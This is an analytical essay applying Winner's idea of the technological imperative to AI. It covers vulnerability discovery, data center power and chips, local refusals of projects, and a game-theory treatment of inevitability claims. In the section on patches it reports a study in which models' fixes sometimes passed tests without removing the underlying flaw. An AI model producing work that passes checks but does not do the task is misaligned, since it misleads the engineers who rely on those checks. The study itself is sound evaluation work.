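Generative AI can require an organization to change how it works even if nobody's goals change. At the software company that doubled its pull requests, people came to review a smaller share of the code, and automated review took over much of the checking. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, argues that software engineering as a whole must reorganize in this direction, putting less effort into writing code and more into specifying and checking it. Winner calls such a requirement a technological imperative. He defines technologies as "structures whose conditions of operation demand the restructuring of their environments."

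### Two kinds of requirement

Some requirements are instrumental, meaning that the device will not function without them. They include its parts and upkeep, and the other machines and organizations it has to work with. Other requirements are economic, meaning resources such as energy, materials, labor and information. Winner admits that the two kinds are not always easy to separate. Gasoline, for example, is a resource, but a car will not run without it.

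Winner took the terms from the sociologist James D. Thompson but changed the economic one. Thompson asked whether a method gets its result with the fewest resources, which leaves room to decide that the result requires too many. Winner asks only what resources the method needs.

His best example of an economic requirement is the heart transplant. Hearts became scarce only once surgeons could transplant them. The operation also required a change in the law, because surgeons needed hearts from donors whose blood was still circulating. In 1968, months after the first human heart transplant, a committee at Harvard proposed that doctors treat permanent loss of brain function as death, and gave the difficulty of obtaining organs as one of its reasons. Many countries changed their laws along these lines, but they have never fully met the demand for hearts, and patients still die on waiting lists.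 Nearly all of these countries nevertheless forbid the sale of organs, which shows that a society may not do everything it could to satisfy a requirement, even when the requirement is real.

### From textile machines to steamships

Winner uses a passage from the economic historian David Landes about the industrial revolution to show how requirements multiply. Textile machines needed power, which created demand for steam engines and coal. The engines and machines were made of iron, and smelting iron took more coal. Steam power made factory cities possible, and these used iron in their mills, water pipes and sewers. Factories needed raw materials from far away and customers for their products, which encouraged people to build railroads and steamships. These used still more iron and coal, and opened new markets for the factories.

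Only some of these links are requirements. A steam engine must have fuel, but Landes says that steam "made possible" the factory city, which is a weaker claim. He also describes the railroad as the product of an opportunity. An opportunity gives people a reason to build something, but if they pass it up, what they already own still works.

Even the firm links left people some choice. Textile machines needed power, but not necessarily steam power. Richard Arkwright's cotton mill at Cromford in England ran on a waterwheel from 1771, and the big mills at Lowell, Massachusetts, relied mainly on water for decades after steam engines were available. Canals carried coal and cotton long before railroads did. A technology usually requires a function, such as turning a shaft or moving heavy goods, and several machines may be able to perform it. Anyone who claims that a technology requires a particular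 machine has to show that the alternatives would not work.

### The argument and its exits

Winner says that the imperative follows a practical logic, not the logic of a formal proof. It is still useful to write out the steps:

1. We want X.
2. We have chosen M as the means to X.
3. M works only if someone supplies N.
4. So someone must supply N.

Winner says that if people ignore this reasoning, the device produces no results or the wrong ones. He says they must also provide "the entire set of means to the means", because N usually has requirements of its own.

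The conclusion holds only while people keep to the first two steps. They cannot consistently want X, insist on M and refuse N, but the argument gives no reason to change one of these rather than another.

People may give up a technology, or settle for less of it, rather than provide what it requires. To fly passengers faster than sound, airlines needed permission to fly over people who would hear the sonic boom. The United States refused it in 1973 by banning civil supersonic flight over land. Concorde flew mainly across the Atlantic until 2003, and passengers on other routes put up with slower planes.

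They may also replace M. In a 2012 essay on the website Cyborgology, Doug Hill used Winner's idea to argue that people can detach themselves from their technologies in theory but not in practice, because the disruption would be unbearable. His example was Japan, where most people then expected the nuclear reactors to reopen after the Fukushima accident. Japan ran no reactors from September 2013 to August 2015, and by the end of 2025 it had restarted only 14 of the 54 it had before the accident. It burned more imported gas and coal and used less electricity. This was expensive and polluting, and the government has since returned to favoring nuclear power, so Hill was right about the pressure to reopen the reactors, but Japan was able to bear the disruption.

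Finally, M may need less N than people assume. The amount depends on how much they use M and how much N each use takes. A typical new American refrigerator used about 1,800 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year in the early 1970s and about 500 in the early 2000s, although refrigerators had grown larger. Government efficiency standards caused much of the drop. A planner who had multiplied the number of refrigerators by the old figure would have concluded that the country needed more power stations than it did.

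### Why refusal gets harder

Winner grants that people can refuse a technology's requirements, but he argues that refusing gets harder as they come to depend on the technology. Once people need it to live, he says, the imperative becomes a moral standard as well as a practical one, and denying it looks like "malice, stupidity, or madness." In public debate it appears as a general need, such as "the need for an increasing supply of electrical power". Refusing to meet that need risks anything from bad service to social chaos. Politicians can understand this without technical training by thinking about jobs and blackouts, and meeting the requirement comes to seem like simple realism.

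Dependence makes each way out harder. People cannot give up X once they need it to stay warm or get to work. Replacing M means abandoning what they have built around it, such as a suburb laid out for cars. Winner says, "Even the most clear-sighted choices may be blind ones," because people often learn what M requires only after choosing it.

This argument is more convincing about maintaining a system than about expanding it. A hospital needs the electricity it already uses, and patients would die without it, but that does not mean the region needs another power station for air conditioners nobody has bought yet. The two needs are easy to confuse because the same wires serve operating rooms and advertising signs, and a power company can defend its whole supply by pointing to the most vital use. Separating the vital uses from the rest would show how much of the requirement carries the moral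 weight Winner describes.

Winner grants that every serious commitment brings obligations, and compares having a technology to having a child. Both bring expense and surprises, but parents owe something to the child, whereas nobody owes anything to a power network, only to the people who rely on it. If those people can get what they need in another way, their society may close the network with a clear conscience.

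### Meeting the requirements in advance

Societies often meet a technology's requirements before it arrives. Winner thinks a study of unintended consequences would miss this, because people make the adjustment beforehand and on purpose. His example is the poorer countries of his time, which studied the industrial nations to find out what a modern economy needed and then tried to supply it. He compares modernity to an airliner for which, after the earliest flights, "tickets must be purchased in advance." The economist W. W. Rostow called these needs preconditions, and they included social changes as well as roads and power stations. Rostow wrote that family and regional ties must partly give way to impersonal systems that judge people by how well they do specialized jobs.

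It is hard to know which social changes a technology requires. Rostow inferred the requirements from countries that had already industrialized, and some of what they had in common may have been unnecessary. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued in 1962 that countries which industrialized late had found substitutes for missing preconditions. Germany lacked Britain's stock of private capital, so its banks financed industry, while in Russia the state provided much of the financing. If Gerschenkron was right, a government that copied the whole British pattern would have disrupted its society more than it needed to. People who prepare for a technology in advance also take a risk that people who adapt afterward do not, because the technology may never come, or may come in a form that needs something else.

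### Two other meanings of the term

Writers also use "technological imperative" for the maxim that people ought to do whatever they can do. The planning theorist Hasan Ozbekhan gave *The triumph of technology* (1967) the subtitle "'can' implies 'ought'". The phrase reverses a principle associated with Kant, that people have a duty to do something only if they are able to. Ozbekhan treated the maxim as a problem for normative planning, which means deciding what is worth doing before deciding how to do it.

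The maxim concerns whether to adopt a technology, while Winner's imperative applies after people have adopted it. A surgeon who transplants a heart because it has become possible is following the maxim. A hospital that looks for donors because it already offers transplants is responding to Winner's imperative, and it would need donors even if it rejected the maxim.

The term can also mean pressure to adopt what rivals have adopted. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who leads frontier safety and governance work at Google DeepMind, described this pressure in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit. He says a new technology opens a door, and military and economic competition "forces us through". Many groups could ignore the technology at first, but if one gains an advantage from it, the others must eventually adopt it or lose resources to that group. This pressure doesn't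 require frequent wars, because people anticipate defeat and prepare for it, much as engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel to avoid crashing a plane.

Dafoe's main case is Japan, whose Tokugawa rulers restricted firearms and most foreign contact for more than two centuries. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships and heavy guns to demand trade. Within fifteen years the regime had fallen, and its successors set out to learn all they could from Western industry. Dafoe overstates how far Japan gave up guns. The Japanese never forgot how to make them, and farmers used them to scare animals off their crops. The case does show outside force ending a society's freedom to decline a technology, but it also shows how long that freedom can last. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that Japan had this freedom only because it was an island and hard to invade.

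The pressure varies over time too. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, found that over about two hundred years countries adopted new technologies faster when power was divided among several states than when a few dominated, apparently because leaders feared attack or coercion. Dafoe himself says military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, though he thinks fear of falling behind a rival still motivates governments.

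Dafoe counts Winner among the scholars who gave technology a will of its own, which Winner denied doing. The real difference between them is that the pressure Dafoe describes depends on competition, while Winner's imperative does not. A single world government would have no competitor forcing it to use cars, but if it used them it would still have to supply roads and fuel. Rivals who trust each other could remove the competitive pressure by agreeing not to adopt a technology, but they could not agree away the fuel that a car needs to run. Competition can also prevent a country from escaping Winner's imperative by giving up M, because it may then lose to a country that keeps it.

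### Software flaws that AI finds

Software security involves both kinds of pressure. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use to break in, and security researchers publish the ones they find in a shared catalog. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 entries for the year on November 13, 2026. Another tally stood at 97,664 the next morning, about twice its figure for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck says searching with AI accounts for most of what the company is seeing.

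That is partly an inference, because VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* attributes only 1,061 of the roughly 35,000 flaws from the first half of the year to AI-assisted discovery. People who report a flaw may not mention how they found it, so the true number is probably much higher. The timing also points to AI, since the monthly total doubled between January and August while models were getting much better at finding flaws.

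Finding a software flaw protects nobody until someone confirms it, writes a fix and gets users to install it. The technology for finding flaws therefore depends on other means, which have not kept up. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which uses its models to search important software for flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the project had found more than 29,000 possible flaws by October, and that staff had been able to check about 6,000 of them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger by November, with 217 marked as fixed. Since September, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

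The gap is smaller than the comparison suggests, because most of the findings are unchecked candidates and, as Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing*, companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix flaws in their own software without listing them in the ledger. Even so, the extra work often falls on people who did not choose to search with AI. Many of them are maintainers, who look after free software, often as volunteers. Anthropic now scans projects only if they join, but VulnCheck says this new service leaves more of the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Even maintainers who decline Anthropic's offer cannot stop other people, including attackers, from searching the same code.

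The argument that defenders must use AI themselves rests on what attackers do. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's Threat Intelligence Group counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The researchers think attackers may be using AI to study newly published fixes, work out what was wrong and attack whoever has not installed them yet. If so, once a fix is published, defenders have to install it before attackers can exploit the flaw. This is the kind of competitive pressure Dafoe describes.

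Most defenders, however, have other ways to respond. VulnCheck, which counts exploited flaws more broadly than Google does, found 495 in the first half of 2026. That was equal to 1.4% of all flaws published, down from 1.9% a year earlier, and the rate for flaws known to have been found with AI was about the same. Security teams can therefore rank flaws instead of treating them all as urgent. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends ranking them by whether attackers are using them, whether the affected system is exposed and how much damage a break-in would do. Even at a steady percentage, the work grows as more flaws are published, since 1.4% of 48,000 is about 670 flaws and 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400. But no single organization runs all the affected software.

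AI may not yet supply the reliable fixes that defenders lack most. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to fix six serious and complicated vulnerabilities under varied conditions. The models seldom closed every route of attack without breaking something else, and some of their fixes passed the tests without removing the underlying flaw. Six hard cases are weak evidence about routine fixes, and newer models may do better. For now, though, Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that such work needs supervision by engineers who know the code.

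Some defenders need AI more than others. A company that makes a browser or an operating system practically has to search its code with AI, because attackers can do so, and no team of people could search as much code as quickly. An ordinary business may find AI attractive but can do without it. It mainly needs to install fixes promptly, which automatic updates can often do, and to keep fewer systems open to the internet. A small volunteer project mainly needs skilled people to check reports and write fixes. AI has made those people scarce by increasing demand for their work, much as transplants created a shortage of donor hearts.

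## Data centers, electricity and chips: what AI requires and what is chosen

AI has also made memory chips, electrical transformers and connections to the power grid scarce. Companies train and run their models in data centers, and they want to build these faster than power companies can connect them. Politicians and executives often treat this demand as something society has to meet. By Winner's logic, people can still drop the goal, change the means, or find that the means require less than they assumed. So it matters how much of the demand comes from using AI at all, and how much comes from choices about models, sites and timing.

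### How much electricity data centers use

The most widely used estimates come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. In *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, the IEA (2026) estimates that data centers used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, about 1.7% of the world's electricity use. (A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.) Data centers built mainly for AI used a little under a third of this, and the rest went to ordinary data centers, which run websites, email and company records. The IEA expects data centers to use about 950 terawatt-hours by 2030, half of it in AI centers.

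These forecasts have been steady so far. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* (April 2025) projected that data centers would use 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030. By November 2026 the projection was roughly 1,000, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that use grew by 17% in 2025, in line with the agency's projections. But one correct year is a weak test, and the agency's 2025 scenarios for 2035 ranged from about 700 to 1,700 terawatt-hours.

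Some earlier forecasts of American data centers' electricity use were too high, and others were too low. In 2007 the Environmental Protection Agency told Congress that the centers could use more than 100 terawatt-hours by 2011. In the middle of the 2010s they were using only about 60, largely because companies had moved their computing into bigger and more efficient centers. The US Department of Energy's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory then predicted about 73 terawatt-hours for 2020, but actual use passed that by 2018. In December 2024 the laboratory estimated that data centers had used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of American electricity, and forecast between 325 and 580 for 2028. A power company that builds for the upper figure could end up with far more capacity than it needs.

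Companies usually describe a new AI site by its power. If a 1-gigawatt site runs at 80% of that on average, in a year it uses

1 gigawatt × 0.8 × 8,760 hours = 7,008 gigawatt-hours, or about 7 terawatt-hours.

The average American household used 10,791 kilowatt-hours in 2022, according to the US Energy Information Administration, so the site would use as much electricity as about 650,000 homes. This estimate depends on the 80% utilization rate. The IEA cites research showing that the biggest companies' data centers use 75% of their grid connection on average, while smaller ones that rent out space use 57%. At 57%, the site would use as much as about 460,000 homes.

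### From chips to power stations

The chain of requirements starts with accelerators, the chips that do the vast number of parallel calculations needed to train and run a model. The table gives the IEA's figures, mostly from early 2026.

| Link | Recent figure | Main bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Training and use | AI centers' electricity use grew 50% in 2025 | Supply of chips and power |
| Accelerator chips | Shipments to grow 2.2-fold from 2025 to 2030 | Packaging and memory |
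| Packaging and memory | Enough memory for about 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year through 2027 | A new chip factory takes about two years |
| Buildings and cooling | 130 kilowatts per rack of chips, up from 13 in 2020 | Power equipment and skilled technicians |
| Grid connections | More than 230 gigawatts waiting in Texas | Waits of five to ten years in many places |
| Transformers | Delivery in two to three years | Special steel and skilled labor |
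| Gas turbines | Orders up 70% in 2025 | Delivery in about five years |
| Nuclear power | 7.1 gigawatts contracted from existing plants since 2024 | First small new reactors due around 2030 |

Chips are the hardest requirement to avoid. An accelerator has to draw data from memory very quickly, so manufacturers package the two close together, and a shortage of packaging capacity held back production in 2025. Memory then became the tighter limit. The leading systems had less than 150 gigabytes of memory in 2023 and should have more than 1,000 by 2027. The fast memory they use also takes three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026.

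Chip factories need helium to cool their equipment, and no substitute works as well. In 2026 the war in the Middle East damaged plants in Qatar that had supplied about a third of the world's helium.

Cooling is necessary too, since nearly all the electricity that enters a chip turns into heat, but the power it takes varies widely. Cooling and other overheads add 10 to 20% to what the computers use in the best large centers, and 50 to 70% in older ones. Much of the difference depends on the building's design and the local climate, which the owner cannot cheaply change later.

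A data center needs electricity, but not from any particular source. Developers in the United States who don't want to wait for a grid connection are planning their own gas plants. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter article, reports that they have proposed 70 gigawatts of onsite power, of which only 5.6 are under construction. The IEA doubts that building onsite is faster for most of them, because turbines are scarce and a reliable onsite plant needs 30 to 70% more capacity than the center uses. It also found that data centers were not the main cause of the worldwide rush for turbines in 2025.

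Nuclear restarts are better described as an opportunity AI created than as something it requires. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for twenty years from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which the owner had closed in 2019 because it was losing money. The deal made the restart worthwhile, but the chips would run just as well on other power, much as Landes's factories could have moved their goods by canal.

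### Does efficiency reduce the total?

The energy needed for each AI task has fallen fast. Google reported that the median Gemini text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours in 2025, after a 33-fold reduction in twelve months. Yet total energy use kept rising, because it also depends on how many tasks people run and which kinds. If each task takes a tenth as much energy, the total still rises when people run more than ten times as many. Generating a video can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as answering a short question.

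The IEA connects this with the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Greater efficiency makes AI cheaper, which encourages people to use more of it. This is probably part of the explanation, but the rising total does not prove it, because people would also use more AI as the models improved. Efficient refrigerators did save power, partly because most kitchens need only one. AI agents have no such limit, because they can work for hours with nobody waiting for the answer.

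Companies could still save a lot of energy by using small models for simple jobs. The IEA notes that small specialized models increasingly match older large ones while using far less energy. It adds that competition and customers' expectations push companies to offer more capability than a task needs. This is the kind of competitive pressure Dafoe describes, not a technical requirement.

American export controls provide a rough test of how many chips a good model needs. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips, not counting earlier experiments. The chips were of a type that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the controls. Earlier that year Meta had used more than 16,000 faster chips to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, which performed about as well. So a model that good did not require as many chips as Meta used. But DeepSeek's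 founder called the export ban his company's main problem, which suggests that it wanted more chips.

### Flexible hours and distant sites

Power systems have to meet demand in the few hours a year when it is highest, so they have spare capacity much of the rest of the time. The IEA calculates that if data centers could cut their demand in 0.1 to 1% of hours, or about 9 to 88 hours a year, existing systems would have room for all the new centers it expects by 2035. The centers would still use fuel in the other hours, but they would require far fewer new power stations and lines.

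Operators have reasons to refuse. Their contracts may penalize interruptions, those who rent out space may not know which jobs can wait, and idle chips are expensive. A leading AI center costs $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt. But a grid operator can offer an earlier connection in return for flexibility, and a center that opened one year sooner would gain 8,760 hours of operation and lose at most 88 a year. For many operators that would be a good bargain, and batteries could cover some of the lost hours.

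Where companies build data centers is also partly a choice. Training a model does not require nearby users, yet of 21 very large AI centers that the IEA examined in the United States, 19 are within 65 kilometers of the center of a city of at least 100,000 people. More than half of planned capacity worldwide is in existing clusters, where data centers may already use 20 to 30% of local electricity. Companies go there for fiber-optic cables, skilled workers and customers, and also for tax breaks, which at least 37 American states offered by late 2025. When a state uses tax breaks to attract data centers, part of the resulting demand for electricity comes from its own policy.

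### Building ahead of proven demand

The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and early in 2026 the leading companies planned to spend about $715 billion that year. All investment in energy in the United States was just under $600 billion in 2024. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026) reports Bloomberg's count of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have promised to spend in future. That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, so it can't be compared directly with a year's spending.

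Planned demand for power is larger still. Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026) reports an IEA finding that fewer than 100 large AI projects would together need 50 gigawatts. In Britain, 140 proposed schemes could also need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's current peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. In Texas, the queue for grid connections grew from 63 to more than 230 gigawatts in about a year, while the state's record peak demand is 85. Developers often apply in several places for one data center, so officials who treat these applications as a forecast will greatly overestimate the need.

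Ordinary chatbot queries cannot explain plans on this scale. The IEA imagines 10 billion queries a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches, and allows a generous 1 watt-hour for each. They would use about 3.6 terawatt-hours a year, less than half of what a 1-gigawatt site would use at full power. If each task took a hundred times as much energy, as some agents and video models may, the same number of tasks would use about 365 terawatt-hours a year, three-quarters of what all data centers used in 2025. The need for new capacity therefore depends heavily on how many of these energy-intensive tasks people will want and pay for. The companies have not published how they expect to divide their capacity among such uses.

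Some of the building meets real demand. The IEA reports that major model providers had three times as many active users and five times as much revenue as a year earlier, and the memory shortage suggests that buyers want more AI servers than manufacturers can make. But companies can also build too early, as some did in China. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review reported, citing Chinese news outlets, that up to 80% of the country's newly built computing capacity was unused. Senior officials, including the president, warned against overinvestment, and developers canceled many projects.

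Once a data center is built, its owner has a strong reason to keep it in use. At an assumed price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year's electricity for the 1-gigawatt site costs about $420 million, which is little compared with the $40 billion or more already spent. Switching the site off would save little, so almost any use that covers the running costs is better than none. The owner might cut prices, give AI features away or add them to products whose users never asked for them. Power companies with spare generating capacity did much the same in the 1920s, when they promoted electric appliances.

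That incentive does not guarantee that owners will find uses for what they build. After the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, much of the new fiber-optic cable lay unused for years, and some of its owners, such as Global Crossing, went bankrupt. AI chips lose their value much sooner than cable, so the pressure to use them is more urgent but doesn't last as long. Power contracts last longer. Some nuclear agreements bind the buyer for up to 25 years, and many American power companies now want data centers to pay for a minimum amount of power for up to 20 years, whether they use it or not. These contracts protect other customers from paying for unused capacity, but they also give the data center's owner another reason to keep the chips in use.

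### Who pays for the grid

A data center can raise or lower other people's electricity bills. Power stations and lines usually account for 40 to 60% of a system's costs, and these costs don't depend on how much power people use. A center that uses spare capacity helps to share them, while one that adds to peak demand may force the system to build more. The IEA found only a weak relationship between demand growth and changes in retail prices from 2019 to 2024, and American states where demand grew faster generally did not have larger price increases. However, these averages can hide local effects, and most of the construction for AI came after this period.

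The strongest evidence of higher costs comes from PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states. In its auctions, owners of power stations sell a promise that the stations will be available in a future year. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $333 for 2027–28, and it reached the legal maximum in the last two auctions. The market's independent monitor called forecast growth in data centers a key cause. Delays in connecting new power stations and changes to the auction rules also contributed. Because the auctions depend on forecasts of demand, households can pay more for capacity to serve data centers that are never built.

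Governments have begun to shift the costs to data centers. Regulators or power companies in 24 American states have approved or proposed measures such as minimum payments and exit fees. From January 2027, Virginia will apply a separate rate class to very large customers with steady demand. Hydro-Québec in Canada has proposed charging data centers above 5 megawatts about twice what large customers now pay. Several technology companies have signed a federal pledge to protect households from infrastructure costs, but the pledge is voluntary. Georgia legislators dropped a bill that would have explicitly banned passing these costs on to consumers.

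Higher charges also show how firm the demand is, because a company that can move its work to another hour or place has a reason to do so once it pays the full cost of not moving it.

### What happened when projects stopped

Data Center Watch, a group that tracks local opposition, counted 20 American projects, worth an estimated $98 billion, that opponents helped block or delay in the second quarter of 2025. That August, the city of St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centers for twelve months. The group's count shows that communities can resist, but it doesn't distinguish projects that ended from those that opened later or somewhere else.

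Singapore is the best-known case of data center demand moving elsewhere. It paused new data centers in 2019 because of the land and power they used. Developers then built across the strait in the Malaysian state of Johor, which soon became one of the fastest-growing data center markets in the world. Singapore later reopened in limited rounds, most recently offering 200 megawatts. The pause gave the city time to set conditions, but much of the power use took place in Malaysia instead. On a smaller scale, Microsoft withdrew a plan for a data center in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in October 2025 after residents objected, and said it would look for another site in the region.

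In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing land for Project Blue, a data center that would have used city water for cooling. The refusal led the developer to switch to a cooling system that needs far less water, while keeping the same site in the surrounding county. The developer had presented the original design as the sensible one, but evidently it could manage without the city's water.

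In the Canadian province of Alberta, developers asked for 16 gigawatts of data center connections, more than the province's peak demand, and the grid operator temporarily capped them at 1.2 gigawatts. The province encourages developers who want more to build their own power stations, so the cap protects the grid without necessarily reducing gas use.

In all five places, from St. Charles to Alberta, a government or a group of residents turned down at least some of what companies wanted, and the local power system kept working. Nobody had to meet the demand at that site or in that form. The cases are weaker evidence that refusal reduces total data center construction, because a company turned away by one place can usually find another that wants the tax revenue. China's canceled projects probably did reduce the total, but they were easy to give up if few customers were waiting for them. A harder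 test would be a refusal that companies could not avoid by moving, made when their existing centers were full.

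## Claims that AI is inevitable, and whether they make themselves true

A town that turns away a data center can expect the company to build it somewhere else. Many AI developers and officials argue similarly that if one company or country declines to build AI, another will. If they are right, refusing achieves little. But the claim may help make itself true if enough people believe it and stop trying to refuse.

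People made similar claims about technology long before modern AI. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who advised the government on technology, told a Senate hearing in 1970 that "man in fact has no choice but to push forward with his technology." Winner quotes this in a note and points out that Brooks had just denied that technological progress was largely autonomous. Brooks's reason was that the world had already committed itself to a technological culture. This is fair for technology as a whole, since billions of people would go hungry without fertilizer and farm machinery, but it does not mean that anyone must build a particular machine. Congress, for example, stopped paying for the supersonic airliner a year later.

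### Forecasts, excuses and bids for support

Some recent statements are plain forecasts. In July 2026 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the question "isn't whether superintelligence will exist, but who will have access to it", according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human abilities. In his August essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he expects people to be using it "in the next few years". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment people invented the transistor.

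Zuckerberg's forecast will be fairly easy to check in a few years, but nobody can rerun history to check Amodei's. Forecasts of when the first general AI system will arrive have also moved a lot. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median forecast on Metaculus, a prediction site, was 2062 in 2020 and had moved to 2032 by April 2026.

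Other statements are excuses for going ahead. Amodei says that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so "nearly as fast", and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. Anthropic gives a similar reason for building something it considers dangerous. Lawfare quotes its view that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). An excuse can be true. If a rival really would release the same thing a month later, holding back delays the release by only a month.

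In a third group of statements, speakers seek support, usually by describing a race and asking the government to help win it or keep out of the way. In January 2026 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI czar, warned that America could "lose the AI race" through pessimism (Bove, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*, 2026). In July the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked first in a coding comparison. Sacks responded by criticizing bans on data centers and proposals for federal agencies to approve models before release (Axios, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026).

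In his essay, Zuckerberg asks for faster construction of power plants and data centers and looser rules on training data. He warns that delaying American models by even a month could risk the country's lead. He also concedes that if American companies get more than a few months ahead, taking more time may produce safer models. How much delay is acceptable therefore depends on the size of the lead, which changes from one release to the next.

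People can have reason to campaign even when they think an outcome is inevitable. A town can be certain that the sea will rise and still campaign for a wall, and Zuckerberg is mostly asking for help to be first to reach the future he predicts. Fast Company Middle East's *What's up with all the tech titan manifestos?* is therefore too quick to mock these essays on the grounds that nobody needs a manifesto for the sunrise. Its better argument separates weak inevitability, meaning that existing AI will not disappear, from strong inevitability, meaning that superintelligence, vast construction and rapid adoption must follow. The strong version needs chips, land, money, permits and customers, all of which people can withhold.

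Amodei's emphasis has changed. In January he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", partly because nobody had a way to enforce a halt. In July he signed a letter asking the American government to help develop ways to slow AI down if necessary. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he also says the government should have the power to block the release of unsafe models. He could reply that these views are consistent, since he is now asking for the means of enforcement that he said were missing in January. If so, his January claim described political conditions at the time, which can change.

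### When a prophecy fulfills itself

In a 1948 essay, Robert Merton imagined a bank that was sound until a rumor spread that it was about to fail. The depositors rushed to withdraw their savings, and because no bank keeps enough cash to pay everyone at once, the bank failed. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. If the bank had been bankrupt all along, the rumor would have been an ordinary correct prediction. Merton also noted that far fewer American banks failed after the government began to insure deposits. Depositors who knew they would get their money back had no reason to rush to withdraw it, even if they heard a rumor.

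The claim that somebody else will build AI could work like the rumor. Suppose two developers must each decide whether to build a powerful but risky model now or wait until they can make it safer. The table shows what one of them gains or loses, in invented units.

| | Rival waits | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | 5 | −5 |
| Developer builds | 3 | 0 |

If p is the chance that the rival builds, the developer can expect on average

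building: 3 × (1 − p) + 0 × p = 3 − 3p

waiting: 5 × (1 − p) − 5 × p = 5 − 10p

Building is better when p, the chance that the rival builds, is more than 2/7, or about 29%. A developer that puts this chance at 20% expects 2.4 from building and 3 from waiting, so it waits. If a confident speech raises its estimate to 40%, it expects 1.8 from building and only 1 from waiting, so it builds. A rival with the same payoffs that hears the same speech will also build, and each will get 0 instead of 5. The speech will look like a good forecast, although both would have waited without it.

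If building alone is instead worth 7, perhaps because the winner takes most of the market, building gives 7 − 7p, which is more than 5 − 10p whatever p is. The developer builds even if it is certain that its rival will wait, so the speech doesn't affect its decision. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. They call the version in which building alone is worth 3 an assurance game, because each side would wait if it were sure the other would too.

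Claims that AI is inevitable can still matter in a prisoner's dilemma if they discourage a government from changing the payoffs. A fine of 3 units for building too early would make building worthwhile only when p was above one-third, so the developer's choice would again depend on its beliefs about the rival. With a fine of more than 5, the developer would wait whatever it expected the rival to do. But legislators who think AI will arrive regardless have little reason to pass such a law. A government would make the same mistake if it heard rumors about its banks and decided that insuring deposits was pointless.

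Investors may also help make claims that AI is inevitable come true. In *The inevitability fetish*, the blogger jodi7768 argues that technology companies could not raise the money to build what they predict without the language of inevitability. This is probably partly right, since investors fund what they expect to succeed. Once invested, they also have a reason to oppose a slowdown, and by July 2026 roughly 40% of the stock market depended on expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

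Even confident forecasts with official backing can fail. In the 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted that more than 1,000 American reactors would be running by 2000. Fast Company Middle East puts the recent number at 96 and attributes the shortfall to public fear of nuclear power, but rising construction costs and slow growth in demand for electricity probably mattered at least as much.

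### What the AI companies did

Axios calls the companies' position a classic prisoner's dilemma, because any company that slows down alone may lose. But waiting while a rival builds is also the worst outcome in an assurance game. Which game the companies are in depends on whether a company would still build if it were confident that its rivals were waiting.

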